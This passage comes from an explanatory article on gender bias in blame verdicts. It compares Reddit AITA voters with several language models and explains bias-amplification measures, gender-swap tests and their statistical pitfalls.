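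The relationship exception is hard to reconcile with the main conclusion. It comes from the same 699 pairs and also disappears at smaller distances. Poor matches could therefore explain both gaps, but if the relationship gap is real, the overall gap is at least partly real too. Betti and colleagues plausibly suggest that norms about relationships may be more closely tied to gender roles, but they tested several topics separately, so one was more likely to stand out by chance.

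The topic is also narrower than it sounds, and the result probably concerns friendships and dating more than marriage. An algorithm sorted the posts into topics by their vocabulary. The most typical words in this topic were "friend", "feel", "talk" and "girl", while "husband" was typical of the family topic.

#### What the matching leaves out

The design does not match stories on the counter-party's gender, so a man complaining about his girlfriend could be matched with a woman complaining about either a boyfriend or a girlfriend. In one pair, both counter-parties were female. A 16-year-old boy was upset that his girlfriend had chosen a party over their last evening together, and a 19-year-old woman was upset that her girlfriend had gone out with a friend instead of coming home. When the counter-parties differ in gender, a harsher verdict on the man might reflect sympathy for the woman he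 quarrelled with, and the study cannot distinguish this from a harsher view of male narrators.

The estimate also covers only 6% of the men's posts. Betti and colleagues say it shouldn't be extended to the whole forum, because it applies to stories that both men and women tell. Most posts have no close counterpart, and some of these may involve the strongest expectations about how a man or a woman should behave. Voters could be fair about loans to mothers but unfair about topics that mostly one gender writes about, and matching would not reveal that unfairness.

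### What the members and the voting rules do to the labels

AITA's voters differ from the general public. In August 2019, a journalist surveyed users with the help of the forum's moderators for VICE's *On Reddit's 'Am I the Asshole?' This Is Who Decides If You're the Asshole* and received more than 15,000 replies. Of the respondents, 63% were female, 77% were between 18 and 34, more than 80% were white and 68% lived in North America. About three-quarters placed themselves on the left or centre-left.

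The share of women is uncertain because women are more likely than men to answer surveys, and one moderator thought hostile teenage boys had probably skipped this one. The political lean may matter more, since Democrats and Republicans showed opposite gender biases in the experiment on defying authority.

A survey of members still doesn't show who judged a particular post. Reddit doesn't disclose who votes, so Betti and colleagues had to assume that each post is judged by a random sample of the same pool of voters. That assumption could fail if, say, women were more likely to open posts about bad boyfriends and men to open posts about work. Voters might also favour narrators of their own gender. If most voters were women, this would produce a skew against men even if men and women favoured their own gender equally.

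Few members write the verdicts that everyone else votes on. In the VICE survey, just over half of respondents had never posted or commented, and 3.6% commented frequently. Votes also depend on earlier votes, as Botzer and colleagues note. A comment that gains an early lead may keep it largely regardless of how many readers would have reached the same verdict independently. The label can therefore reflect the opinions of the first people to comment and vote.

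Reducing the votes to a single verdict can exaggerate a small bias in a close case and hide a large one in a clear case. If 55% of voters would blame a man for cancelling a holiday with his partner and 45% would blame a woman for doing the same, opinion differs by only ten points, but the man is labelled "at fault" and the woman "not at fault". If 90% would blame a man for a worse act and 70% would blame a woman, the gap is twice as large, but both are labelled "at fault". A dataset that keeps the full tally of votes avoids this problem.

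Popularity affects which posts enter a dataset. Botzer and colleagues found that posts with favourable judgments scored higher on the forums they studied. If AITA works the same way, researchers who keep only high-scoring posts will collect too many narrators who were judged innocent. If the effect is stronger for one gender, this filter would also change the gender skew in the verdicts.

Relying on gender tags also narrows the sample. Betti and colleagues could identify the narrator's age and gender in only 15.6% of posts. In many of the others, voters could guess the narrator's gender from clues such as a mention of a pregnancy. Voters may react differently to a guess than to an explicit "28m", and none of the AITA studies can measure the skew among narrators whose gender they could not identify.

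## How is bias amplification measured?

Researchers measure bias amplification by comparing the gender difference in a model's verdicts with the gender difference in a set of human verdicts. They can express each difference as a gap in percentage points, a share or a ratio, and this choice can determine whether the model appears to amplify or reduce bias. Gender-swap tests use their own measures.

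An invented example helps compare the measures. A forum labels 300 of 1,000 male narrators and 200 of 1,000 female narrators as at fault. Two models then judge the same 2,000 stories. Model A blames 350 men and 150 women, and Model B blames 90 men and 40 women.

### Who makes up the blamed?

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, proposed the first score for bias amplification. They studied models that describe photographs. Women were the cooks in about two-thirds of the cooking photographs used for training, but in 84% of the photographs that the trained model described as cooking. The score starts from a simple share:

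b(o, g) = c(o, g) ÷ [c(o, men) + c(o, women)]

Here c(o, g) is the number of times that outcome o occurs with gender g. If the outcome is "at fault", b(at fault, men) is men's share of all the narrators at fault. In the example's labels it is 300 ÷ 500, or 0.60. The amplification score is the average change in this share:

mean amplification = (1 ÷ |O|) × Σ [b̃(o, g) − b\*(o, g)]

The share b\* comes from the training labels, and b̃ comes from the model's outputs. |O| is the number of outcomes, and |G| is the number of genders. The sum includes only combinations in which b\* is above 1 ÷ |G|. With two genders, a gender counts towards the score only if it makes up more than half of the cases.

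With "at fault" as the only outcome, model A's share is 350 ÷ 500 = 0.70, so its score is +0.10. Model B's share is 90 ÷ 130 = 0.69, so its score is +0.09. The scores are nearly equal, although model B labels only about a quarter as many people "at fault" as model A does.

### Allowing for who writes the stories

This score is weak because it compares men's share of the blame with one half, whatever their share of the stories. In the AITA sample that Betti and colleagues collected, men were at fault nearly twice as often as women, but women wrote almost two-thirds of the posts. The rates derived from their totals imply that men made up almost exactly half of the narrators at fault. The score would therefore barely reflect a skew of 14 percentage points. With slightly more women in the sample, it would indicate that the labels blame women more.

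*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) gives an example of how badly this can mislead. In a version recast as verdicts, the labels put 30 of 90 women and 20 of 30 men at fault. Men are at fault twice as often, but women are 60% of those at fault. Suppose a model blames every man and no women. Women's share of those at fault falls from 60% to zero, so the model scores −0.6, which looks like a large reduction in bias.

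Their own measure compares each gender with itself. For each gender g, it uses two quantities:

Δ(g) = P(model blames | g) − P(labels blame | g)

y(g) = 1 if P(g and at fault) > P(g) × P(at fault) in the labels, and 0 otherwise

P means probability, and the vertical bar means "given". So Δ(g) is the change in the blame rate for that gender, and y(g) records whether the labels blame that gender more than they would if gender and blame were unrelated. The measure averages over the genders, and over the outcomes if there are several:

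BiasAmp = average of [y(g) × Δ(g) − (1 − y(g)) × Δ(g)]

The formula takes the change in blame rate for the gender blamed more in the labels, subtracts the change for the other gender, and divides by two. In the invented example, men have y = 1 and women have y = 0. Model A raises men's rate by 0.05 and lowers women's by 0.05, so its score is (0.05 + 0.05) ÷ 2 = +0.05. Model B lowers men's rate by 0.21 and women's by 0.16, so its score is (−0.21 + 0.16) ÷ 2 = −0.025.

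With two genders and one kind of verdict, this is half the change in the percentage-point gap. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on automated scoring of English learners' work, subtracts the gap in the data from the gap in the model's predictions, without halving the result. By that formula, model A scores +10 points and model B scores −5.

The measure is "directional" because it separates two kinds of error that Zhao and colleagues' score combines. Gender can affect the model's verdict, or the verdict can affect its prediction of gender. In one set of photographs, men's share of the people pictured with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. Wang and Russakovsky found that this happened because the model predicted from a keyboard that the person was a man, even though it also missed keyboards in pictures of men. This second kind of error matters less for AITA, where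 a tag such as "28m" already gives the narrator's gender.

The directional measure can also mislead when the labels blame both genders equally. There is then no existing skew for the model to extend, so y is 0 for both genders. Suppose the labels blame 30% of men and 30% of women, and a model blames 40% of men and 30% of women. The formula gives −0.05, which indicates reduced bias, even though the model created a ten-point gap. The plain change in the gap measures this correctly.

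### Why a lenient model gets two answers

Model B amplifies the skew by some measures and reduces it by others.

| Measure | Question it answers | Labels | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in points | Out of 100 men and 100 women, how many more men are at fault? | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Directional measure | Have the two rates moved further apart? | – | +0.05 | −0.025 |
| Zhao score | Do men make up more of those at fault? | – | +0.10 | +0.09 |
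| Ratio of rates | How many times likelier is a man to be at fault? | 1.50 | 2.33 | 2.25 |
| Odds ratio | How do men's odds of blame compare with women's? | 1.71 | 3.05 | 2.37 |

All of these figures are correct. The gap is useful for estimating how many users a bias could affect, and it is smaller for Model B than for the labels. But men make up a larger share of the people Model B blames than of those blamed in the labels, so someone who reviews only those cases would notice a stronger skew.

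The ratio of rates also depends on which verdict one counts. Women are cleared 1.14 times as often as men under the labels, and 1.05 times as often under model B. The model increases men's relative risk of blame but narrows the relative gap in clearance rates. The odds ratio avoids this inconsistency because switching the verdict only inverts it.

This problem is well known in research on health inequality. *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* compared rich and poor people in 43 low- and middle-income countries. Ratios between the groups tended to be higher where the overall rate was low, and for some kinds of maternity care the overall rate explained up to 89% of the variation in the ratio. Percentage-point differences were largest when the overall rate was in the middle of the range and small when it was very low or very high. *Variations in relative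 health inequalities* describes a rule of thumb that every measure comparing two groups' rates tends to change when the overall rate changes.

Odds ratios and ratios of rates can show different trends in the same data. *Monitoring trends in socioeconomic health inequalities* gives a hypothetical example in which smoking rates fall from 75% to 60% in a low social class and from 60% to 43% in a high one. The ratio of the rates rises from 1.25 to 1.40, while the odds ratio stays at about 2.

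Many language models rarely blame the narrator, which limits how large a gender gap they can show. Of the four models that Sharma and colleagues tested, DeepSeek found the narrator at fault in only 4% of cases. In a sample with equal numbers of men and women, a model with that rate could show a gap of at most eight points, even if it blamed only men, so it could not exceed the 14-point gap on AITA.

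The measures can rank the same models differently. Changing the counter-party from a man to a woman multiplied the odds of blame by 8.1 for Llama-70B and by 2.7 for Qwen-32B. But Llama blamed the narrator in 8% of cases, compared with 25% for Qwen, and when Sharma and colleagues combined all their gender comparisons, the net shift in verdicts favouring women was smaller for Llama (2.4 percentage points) than for Qwen (5.2).

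One remedy is to compare a model with people at the same overall rate of blame. Suppose model B rates each story for fault, and its developers lower the threshold for blame until it blames 500 narrators, the same number as in the labels. If its odds ratio stayed at 2.37, it would blame about 329 men and 171 women. The gap would be 16 percentage points, well above the 10 in the labels, which would suggest that the model's low overall rate of blame had hidden a stronger response to gender or to something related to it. But the odds ratio might change with the threshold, so a researcher would need to lower the threshold and measure the gap directly. A researcher testing a chat assistant could ask it for a fault rating from 0 to 100 instead of a verdict.

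Wang and Russakovsky made such an adjustment to one of the models that Zhao and colleagues tested. The model identified the person as a man in 75.6% of photographs, when the true figure was 71.2%. After they adjusted the threshold to correct this, the Zhao score fell from 0.040 to 0.001, which shows that almost all of the apparent amplification had come from a general tendency to answer "man".

### Measuring the effect of a gender swap

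None of these measures shows whether a model responded to the narrator's gender or to differences in the stories men and women tell. To separate the two, researchers need to swap the narrator's gender within each story. Suppose both models judge all 2,000 stories twice, once with a male narrator and once with a female one. Each model's verdicts sort the stories into four groups: at fault in both versions, not at fault in both, at fault only with a male narrator, and at fault only with a female narrator. The last two groups are flips, where the verdict changed with the narrator's gender.

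| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| At fault only with a male narrator | 180 | 48 |
| At fault only with a female narrator | 40 | 8 |
| Flip rate | 11% | 2.8% |
| Share of flips against men | 82% | 86% |
| Net effect | 7 points | 2 points |
| McNemar's statistic | 89 | 29 |

The flip rate is the proportion of stories whose verdict changed in either direction when a gender was changed. It includes changes that gender might have caused, but also random variation. Sharma and colleagues asked each model for five verdicts on every gender version of 150 posts. GPT-5 mini's verdicts matched its own majority 90 to 93% of the time, which implies that two runs on identical text would disagree in roughly 10 to 20% of cases. Its verdicts differed between gender versions in 10.7% of comparisons, which is within that range, so the flip rate alone doesn't show that gender had any effect.

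The direction of the flips is much better evidence, because random changes should favour women and men about equally often. Sharma and colleagues counted a flip as favouring women if the model blamed a narrator as a man but cleared the same narrator as a woman, or if it blamed a narrator only when the counter-party was a woman. For GPT-5 mini, 73% of flips favoured women.

The share of flips that go in one direction doesn't measure how common flips are. Model B's flips are slightly more one-sided than model A's, but it has only about a quarter as many. The net effect accounts for both by subtracting the number of flips in one direction from the number in the other and dividing by the number of stories. For model A, this is (180 − 40) ÷ 2,000, or 7 percentage points, which is the size of the counterfactual gap.

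McNemar's test checks whether the imbalance is too large to be chance. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the formula:

χ² = (n₁₂ − n₂₁)² ÷ (n₁₂ + n₂₁)

Here n₁₂ and n₂₁ are the numbers of flips in each direction. If gender had no effect, a flip would be equally likely to go either way, and χ² would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Both models have χ² values far above 3.84.

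When there are few flips, the version of the test can determine whether a result is significant. Fagerland and colleagues re-analysed a trial in which 22 of 161 cancer patients changed status after treatment, 16 for the better and 6 for the worse. The standard test gave a p-value of 0.033, below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, but the "exact" version gave 0.053. They recommend against the exact version because it misses too many real effects.

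With many stories, by contrast, even a small imbalance can be statistically significant. If 10% of verdicts flipped across 11,270 posts, the number Sharma and colleagues used, a net effect of about 0.6 percentage points would be significant. A tiny p-value therefore shows that the gap is unlikely to be zero, but not that it is large or that it exceeds the gap in people's verdicts.

#### Two odds ratios from the same swaps

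Gender swaps can also produce two very different odds ratios. The first divides the flips in one direction by the flips in the other, and describes how gender changes the odds for a particular story. For model A, it is 180 ÷ 40, or 4.5. The second ignores the pairing and compares overall rates. Model A's counts for the stories as written and its flips are consistent with blaming 570 of the 2,000 male versions and 430 of the 2,000 female ones, which gives an odds ratio of 1.46.

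An odds ratio that compares verdicts within each story can be much higher than one that compares overall rates, because it leaves out the stories on which gender made no difference. Sharma and colleagues' ratio of 9.2 for GPT-5 mini is of the first kind, since their regression gives every post its own baseline. Betti and colleagues' ratio of 1.52 for matched human verdicts compares overall rates, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show that models are far more biased than people. The 9.2 also describes a change in the counter-party's gender, while the 1.52 describes a difference in the narrator's.

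### Matching the labels for the wrong reasons

A model that responds only to conduct, and so has no counterfactual gap, can match the label skew exactly, but so can a model that responds to gender. Model C blames 300 men and 200 women, as the labels do, but when the narrators' genders are swapped, it blames 250 narrators in the men's stories and 250 in the women's. Its amplification scores are all zero, yet it has a counterfactual gap of five points. Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models* that a score of zero does not imply that a model's predictions are unbiased.

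Whether model C exaggerates human bias depends on how people would judge the swapped stories. If their gap were also five points, the model would be as biased as they are. If their gap were zero, the labels' ten-point skew would come entirely from the stories. Model C would then have underestimated the difference in conduct by five points and added five points of gender bias. Its total skew would still match the labels', so comparing the two would not reveal the bias.

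People are harder to test than models because anyone who reads both versions of a story is likely to notice the edit. Researchers therefore usually show each version to different people and compare the overall rates. They can compare these results with a model's net effect in points, or with its odds ratio of the second kind. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compared eleven models with people on the same four experiments.

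The comparison also needs a margin of error, because it subtracts one uncertain number from another. Even with 2,000 stories, the labels' 10-point gap in the invented example has a margin of about four points either way. Wang and Russakovsky found that their amplification scores could also vary considerably when they retrained the same kind of model. Of 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed, 25 reported a fairness measure without error bars.

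### Comparing different cases

A model's verdicts may also cover different stories from the human ones. Suppose half the forum's posts are about family, where men and women are each at fault 20% of the time, and half are about relationships, where 40% of men and 20% of women are at fault. Overall, 30% of men and 20% of women are at fault, as in the labels above. If a model copies every label perfectly but a researcher tests it only on relationship posts, its gap is 20 points, compared with 10 in the full set of labels, and it seems to have doubled the skew.

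Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found this mistake in comparisons of an image generator with its training data. They gave Stable Diffusion prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", covering 62 occupations, and compared the percentage of women in its pictures with the percentage in training images whose captions mentioned the same occupation. For each occupation, they calculated:

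amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so each term is the distance from an even split. Women made up 25% of engineers in the training images and 10% in the generated ones, which gives 40 − 25, or 15 points of amplification. Amplification averaged 12.57 points across occupations and prompts.

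But the training captions differed from the researchers' prompts, which never mentioned gender. Captions often mention a person's gender when it is unusual for the job. They stated it for 68% of the images showing female mechanics, compared with 30% of those showing male mechanics. Among training images of engineers whose captions didn't mention gender, only 10% showed women, the same percentage as in the model's images.

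Seshadri and colleagues then made the comparison fairer in stages.

| Training images used for comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure slightly understates the model's amplification, because many of those captions stated the person's gender and the model followed them. With captions that didn't state it, amplification was 2.05 points. Even so, most of the original 12.57 points came from the comparison, not the model. Some amplification also remained for two of the four prompts under both restrictions, so the result doesn't show that amplification always comes from the comparison.

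Zhao and colleagues' score is especially prone to this error because it assumes that the test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. The score is convenient because it needs no human labels for the test cases, but AITA studies often break its assumption. Sharma and colleagues kept only posts with at least 70% agreement and exactly one counter-party, while Betti and colleagues also included divided verdicts. If a model's gap on the first set were larger than the forum's gap on the second, the selection of posts could explain the difference. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) avoids the problem by comparing predictions with the true labels of the same test cases, and gives extra weight to rare groups.

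### Which baseline, and what counts as amplification?

Even when the cases match, researchers must choose whose judgments to use as the baseline. Wang and Russakovsky tested a language model that filled in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations. The same outputs had an amplification score of +0.137 when they assumed that "he" and "she" should be equally common, +0.037 when they used frequencies from Wikipedia, and −0.125 when they used United States employment figures.

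They also caution that amplification measures treat the data as the truth, so a model that reproduces biased labels perfectly gets a perfect score. They consider the measures unsuitable where the truth is unknown or a system ought not to reproduce the labels. Verdicts on AITA fit that description fairly well. An amplification score can still show whether a model departs from the forum's judgments, but not whether the model's judgments or the forum's are fairer.

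Some recent papers define amplification differently. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, use "bias amplification" only when comparing a model with its own training data, and call anything else a difference in bias. By that definition, comparing a chat assistant with AITA would rarely count, because outsiders usually can't tell which posts the assistant was trained on. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) counts a result as amplification only if the model's difference is in the opposite direction to the difference in the data. Neither model A nor model B would qualify, since both blame men more, as the labels do.

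The sign of a score can also mislead. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) subtracts women's share in a language model's training text from their share in its output, and counts a positive result as amplification. If women's share of engineers rose from 10% in the training text to 20% in the output, the result would be positive even though the imbalance had shrunk. Seshadri and colleagues' formula would correctly return −10.

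#### Measuring free text and relative change

Nair and colleagues designed their own measure for free text, which matters because people asking for advice rarely want a one-word verdict. They remove the gendered words from image captions and train a classifier to guess the person's gender from what remains. If it guesses more accurately from a model's captions than from people's, the model's descriptions differ more by gender than people's do. In one test, objects appeared equally often with men and women, but the verbs differed, with more men lying on beds and more women sitting on them. Measures that count only objects found no bias. Nair and colleagues' estimate of bias rose from 0.64 to 0.89 as they increased the difference in verbs.

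It builds on a measure for simple labels called DPA, which Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, designed partly to work when the labels contain no skew. For verdicts, a small model would learn to predict blame from gender, first using the human labels and then the tested model's outputs. If its success is D on the labels and M on the outputs, then:

DPA = (M − D) ÷ (M + D)

The result lies between −1 and 1. Dividing by the sum makes a given increase count for more when the original bias was small.

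DPA depends on the measure of success, and plain accuracy would be a poor one for AITA. A predictor that always answers "not at fault" matches 75% of the labels in the invented example and 93.5% of model B's verdicts. DPA would therefore be positive for model B just because model B is lenient. Tokas and colleagues allow other measures, and one that weights both verdicts equally would avoid this problem.

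#### Dividing by the human gap

The measure closest to the everyday meaning of exaggeration divides the gender difference in a model's ratings by the difference in people's ratings. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, asked six models to rate the personality of a job candidate, telling them only the candidate's sex and that the candidate had been hired. When Claude answered in Korean, it rated women 2.04 standard deviations more emotional than men. Korean women's and men's ratings of themselves differed by 0.41, so Claude's difference was five times as large. Choi and colleagues warn that rating a stranger is a different psychological task from rating oneself, and they present the ratio only as a comparison of size.

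Choi and colleagues also found that a ratio close to 1 can hide large differences. Syn-Pro, a Japanese-focused model, had an overall emotionality gap of 0.54, against a human gap of 0.47, but it exaggerated the difference in sentimentality and slightly reversed the one in anxiety. They call this pattern reorganization. Similarly, a model could match people's overall gap on AITA while judging men too harshly in relationship stories and too leniently in family stories.

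Dividing a model's gap by the human gap becomes unreliable when the human gap is small or uncertain. Betti and colleagues estimated the human gap for the matched AITA stories at 6 points, with a confidence interval from 2 to 10. A model with a 10-point gap on the same stories could therefore be anywhere from equally biased to five times as biased as people.

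## Do model verdicts change when only the genders change?

Most verdicts stay the same, but the ones that change usually favour women. When Sharma and colleagues changed one person's gender in a story, four models changed between 5.2% and 19.1% of their verdicts, and 64 to 73% of those changes favoured women. The other person's gender affected verdicts more than the narrator's did. Narrators of either gender got more blame when they had quarrelled with a woman.

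### How the researchers swapped the genders

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote the 11,270 AITA posts so that each story had four versions: a man in conflict with a man, a man with a woman, a woman with a man, and a woman with a woman. It was told to change as few words as possible.

Some stories needed more than new pronouns. If the narrator changed gender and had a partner outside the conflict, the partner changed gender too, to avoid creating a same-sex couple. Other bystanders kept their gender. If a swap made a man pregnant, the pregnancy moved to the woman in the couple, along with related details such as backache. If a swap contradicted the story, or the conflict made sense for only one gender, GPT-4o had to answer "shift not logical" instead of rewriting it. All 11,270 posts have four versions, so stories that failed this test were presumably dropped. The results therefore provide little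 evidence about conflicts that only men or only women have, as do the matched pairs that Betti and colleagues studied.

Crowd workers read 100 of the finished versions, with three workers assigned to each. They gave average scores of 4.2 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.4 for coherence, and found something inconsistent in about 3%. The researchers also checked 50 rewrites themselves. The intended gender was clear for every counter-party but for only 92% of narrators, probably because narrators mostly refer to themselves as "I".

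### The counter-party's gender matters more

Each model judged all four versions of every story. The net effects below are in percentage points, and a positive number favours women.

| Model | Verdicts that changed | Changes favouring women | Net effect of narrator's gender | Net effect of counter-party's gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6.3% | 64% | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% | 1.6 | 8.1 |
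| Llama-70B | 5.2% | 73% | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Qwen-32B | 19.1% | 64% | 1.1 | 9.4 |

The DeepSeek model is a version of Qwen with extra training in reasoning, so the four tests are not fully independent. Each post also appears in four comparisons, which makes the published confidence intervals somewhat too narrow. Neither problem could plausibly produce an imbalance this large.

The rates of blame show the pattern more directly. The narrator comes first in each heading.

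| Model | Man against man | Man against woman | Woman against man | Woman against woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 14% | 23% | 13% | 21% |
| Llama-70B | 7% | 11% | 6% | 10% |
| Qwen-32B | 20% | 30% | 20% | 29% |

Every model blamed men in conflict with women most often, but every model also blamed women in conflict with women more often than men in conflict with men. The models were therefore not consistently harsher on men. For example, a woman who asks one of these models about a quarrel with her sister is more likely to be told she was wrong than a man who asks about the same quarrel with his brother.

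In some posts, GPT-5 mini's verdict turned against the narrator when the counter-party was a woman. The forum had blamed the narrator in 32.5% of these posts, compared with 16.6% of posts where no swap changed the model's verdict. So the harsher verdict matched the forum's in about a third of these cases, and the model had excused the narrator when the counter-party was a man. However, the forum judged only the original version of each post, and in some originals the counter-party was already a woman. Part of the effect may be a failure to blame people who mistreat men.

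Sharma and colleagues suggest that the narrator's gender matters less because models, like some people, may react against women who assert their own interests. More frequent mentions of the counter-party's gender could also explain some of the difference between the two effects. In the story about the contact lenses, making the male narrator a woman changes one letter, from "28m" to "28f". Making his boyfriend a girlfriend changes 14 words, because the story repeatedly refers to the boyfriend as "he", "him" and "his". A fairer comparison would use stories that mention each person's gender equally often.

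The counter-party effect also appears when models answer as a persona. On a subset of 766 posts, the researchers told the models to respond as a person, a man or a woman from one of 19 countries. In the three models that blamed narrators often enough to test, blame still rose with a female counter-party for every country and type of persona. In people, the women-are-wonderful effect seems to be weaker in countries with more gender equality, but the models' bias showed no clear link with equality. This is only weak evidence that models differ from people, since a model told to answer as a Norwegian may not reason much like one. Bolzoni and Capraro tested newer models on dilemmas about harming someone and found that the victim's gender affected several models but not three others.

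### Why nine times the odds can mean nine more points

In the regression by Sharma and colleagues, a female counter-party multiplied GPT-5 mini's odds of blame by 9.2. Yet the model's rate of blame for male narrators rose only from 14% to 23%, an odds ratio of about 1.8. The regression's figure is the change in odds for a given post, whereas the smaller ratio compares blame rates across the whole collection.

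An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose that a model judges 100 posts in which the counter-party is a man. The narrator is so clearly innocent in 73 of them that the chance of blame is one in 10,000. The model is almost certain to blame the narrator in nine others, and the chance of blame is 30% in the remaining 18. Suppose also that changing the counter-party to a woman multiplies the odds of blame by 9.2 for every post.

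The chance of blame in the 18 open cases rises from 30% to 80%. For the clearly innocent narrators it rises to about one in 1,100, which makes no practical difference, and the clearly guilty ones would be blamed either way. The model would blame about 14 narrators before the swap and about 23 after it.

The same problem arises in medical trials run in several hospitals. Kahan (2014), in *Accounting for centre-effects in multicentre trials with a binary outcome*, explains that the odds ratio within a hospital and the one across all hospitals differ more when results vary more between hospitals. In the gender-swap regression, each post corresponds to a hospital, and posts vary enormously in how blameworthy their narrators are.

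*Making apples from oranges* points out that this discrepancy appears even in a perfect randomized trial of any size, so it does not mean that the experiment went wrong. In the paper's example, a treatment multiplies everyone's odds by ten in a population whose starting risks range from almost zero to near certainty. The overall rate rises only from 50% to about 62%, an odds ratio of 1.6.

Even as a figure for a single post, 9.2 may be too high. When only the counter-party's gender changed, 2,263 of GPT-5 mini's flips favoured women and 447 went the other way, a ratio of about 5. If the regression's assumptions held, that ratio should be close to 9.2. Both methods give 2.7 for Qwen, but for Llama they give 4.4 and 8.1. The regression assumes a particular spread of blameworthiness across posts, which may fit some models' verdicts badly.

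### Romantic partners, families and housework

Changing one partner's gender also changes whether the couple is same-sex or different-sex, as in the case of the man who would not move near his partner's university. Perhaps the models were lenient towards gay couples, and the partner's gender did not matter in itself.

The four rates of blame are evidence against leniency toward same-sex couples as a general explanation. If models were simply more lenient toward these couples, changing a boyfriend to a girlfriend would increase blame for male narrators and reduce it for female ones. GPT-5 mini's rate rose for both, by nine points for men and eight for women. None of the four models showed a significant difference between the increases for male and female narrators. These figures combine couples with relatives, friends and colleagues, so they could still mask a smaller effect limited to couples.

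Sharma and colleagues also found the bias when they repeated their analysis on 6,855 posts that were explicitly not about romantic partners. A female counter-party still raised the odds of blame significantly in all four models, by factors ranging from 2.1 for Qwen to 4.2 for Llama. A female narrator still received significantly less blame from three models, while Qwen's result narrowly missed significance.

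The gender effect seems to be stronger when the counter-party is a romantic partner. Without those posts, Llama's odds ratio fell from 8.1 to 4.2, and GPT-5 mini's fell from 9.2 to no more than 4.2. Odds ratios of this kind are hard to compare between different sets of posts, but the changed verdicts show the same pattern. Romantic partners were the counter-parties in 59% of the posts where GPT-5 mini's verdict turned against the narrator once the counter-party was a woman, compared with 32% of the posts where no swap changed its verdict.

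For a finer breakdown, Llama-70B labelled each post with whichever of 47 themes applied. The table compares posts with and without each theme, after accounting for the other themes. The numbers are differences in the net effect of the counter-party's gender, in percentage points, and "n.s." marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| Theme | GPT-5 mini | Llama-70B | Qwen-32B | DeepSeek |
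|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | +3.3 | +1.3 | +3.3 | +1.3 |
| Communication | +4.4 | +1.1 | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| Marriage | +7.3 | +2.7 | +7.7 | +0.9 (n.s.) |
| Housework | +5.1 | +1.8 (n.s.) | +7.2 | +0.1 (n.s.) |
| Friends | −4.7 | −2.6 | −5.3 | −0.8 (n.s.) |
| Family | −4.6 | −2.5 | −5.3 | −1.9 |

A negative number means that the bias was weaker than in other posts, not that it favoured men. The figures for relationships and family are the most reliable because they rest on thousands of posts and are consistent across all four models. Only 336 posts involved housework, and only two models showed a clear effect for them. The theme labels, which Llama assigned, are also imperfect. When the researchers labelled 102 posts by hand, Llama's labels scored 0.72 against theirs, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the disagreement came from Llama choosing too many or too few themes.

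One would expect ideas about what men owe women to matter most in stories about housework and marriage. A man who leaves the dishes to his wife fits a familiar complaint that doesn't apply to a man who leaves them to his husband. But if models were applying stereotypes about lazy husbands, the narrator's gender ought to matter more in stories about housework too. It showed no comparable pattern, and its only significant link with any theme was with education in GPT-5 mini.

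The human evidence only partly matches this. The gap Betti and colleagues found also came from relationship stories rather than family ones, but their relationship topic included many stories about friends, and three of the four models showed a weaker bias in friendships.

### How the models rated the counter-party

To test whether the models also judged the counter-party differently, Sharma and colleagues had each model rate that person from 1 to 10 on seven qualities in 15% of the posts. When the counter-party was a woman, all four models gave her higher ratings for sympathy, harm suffered, reasonableness, vulnerability and need for protection. They gave her lower ratings for responsibility for the conflict and control over it. The average differences were around half a point or less.

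Ratings tended to rise more in stories where the verdict changed. With a male narrator, GPT-5 mini's rating of the counter-party's reasonableness rose by 0.82 points in stories where the swap turned the model's verdict against him, and by 0.41 points where the model still cleared him. Ratings of harm, sympathy and reasonableness were most consistently linked to changed verdicts, each in three of the four models. DeepSeek showed almost no such links.

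For GPT-5 mini and Llama, reasonableness predicted the flips better than vulnerability or need for protection did, which would be unexpected if protectiveness were the whole explanation. This suggests a simpler account, in which a model takes a more favourable view of a woman's side of a quarrel and the narrator looks worse by comparison. A women-are-wonderful effect could then produce both the leniency towards female narrators and the severity towards people who quarrel with women. It would not explain why the counter-party's gender matters so much more than the narrator's.

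These ratings cannot show that a model blamed the narrator *because* it rated the counter-party as more reasonable or more badly hurt. The two questions overlap, since someone who thinks the narrator was wrong will usually think the other person had a point. Both answers could also follow from some other association with women. To test for a cause, researchers could change how much harm the story describes while keeping the genders fixed, and see whether the gender gap in verdicts shrinks.

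### Two earlier studies

In *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024), Levy, Adler and colleagues had already tested models on much shorter stories and found that they favour women. They wrote 29 disagreements between married couples on subjects such as money, childcare, chores and sex. In one, a spouse insists that the other stay at home with the children, while the other wants the option to work. They never stated anyone's gender. Instead, they gave the spouses typical women's names, typical men's names or gender-neutral ones, in all nine pairings, and asked thirteen models which spouse was right.

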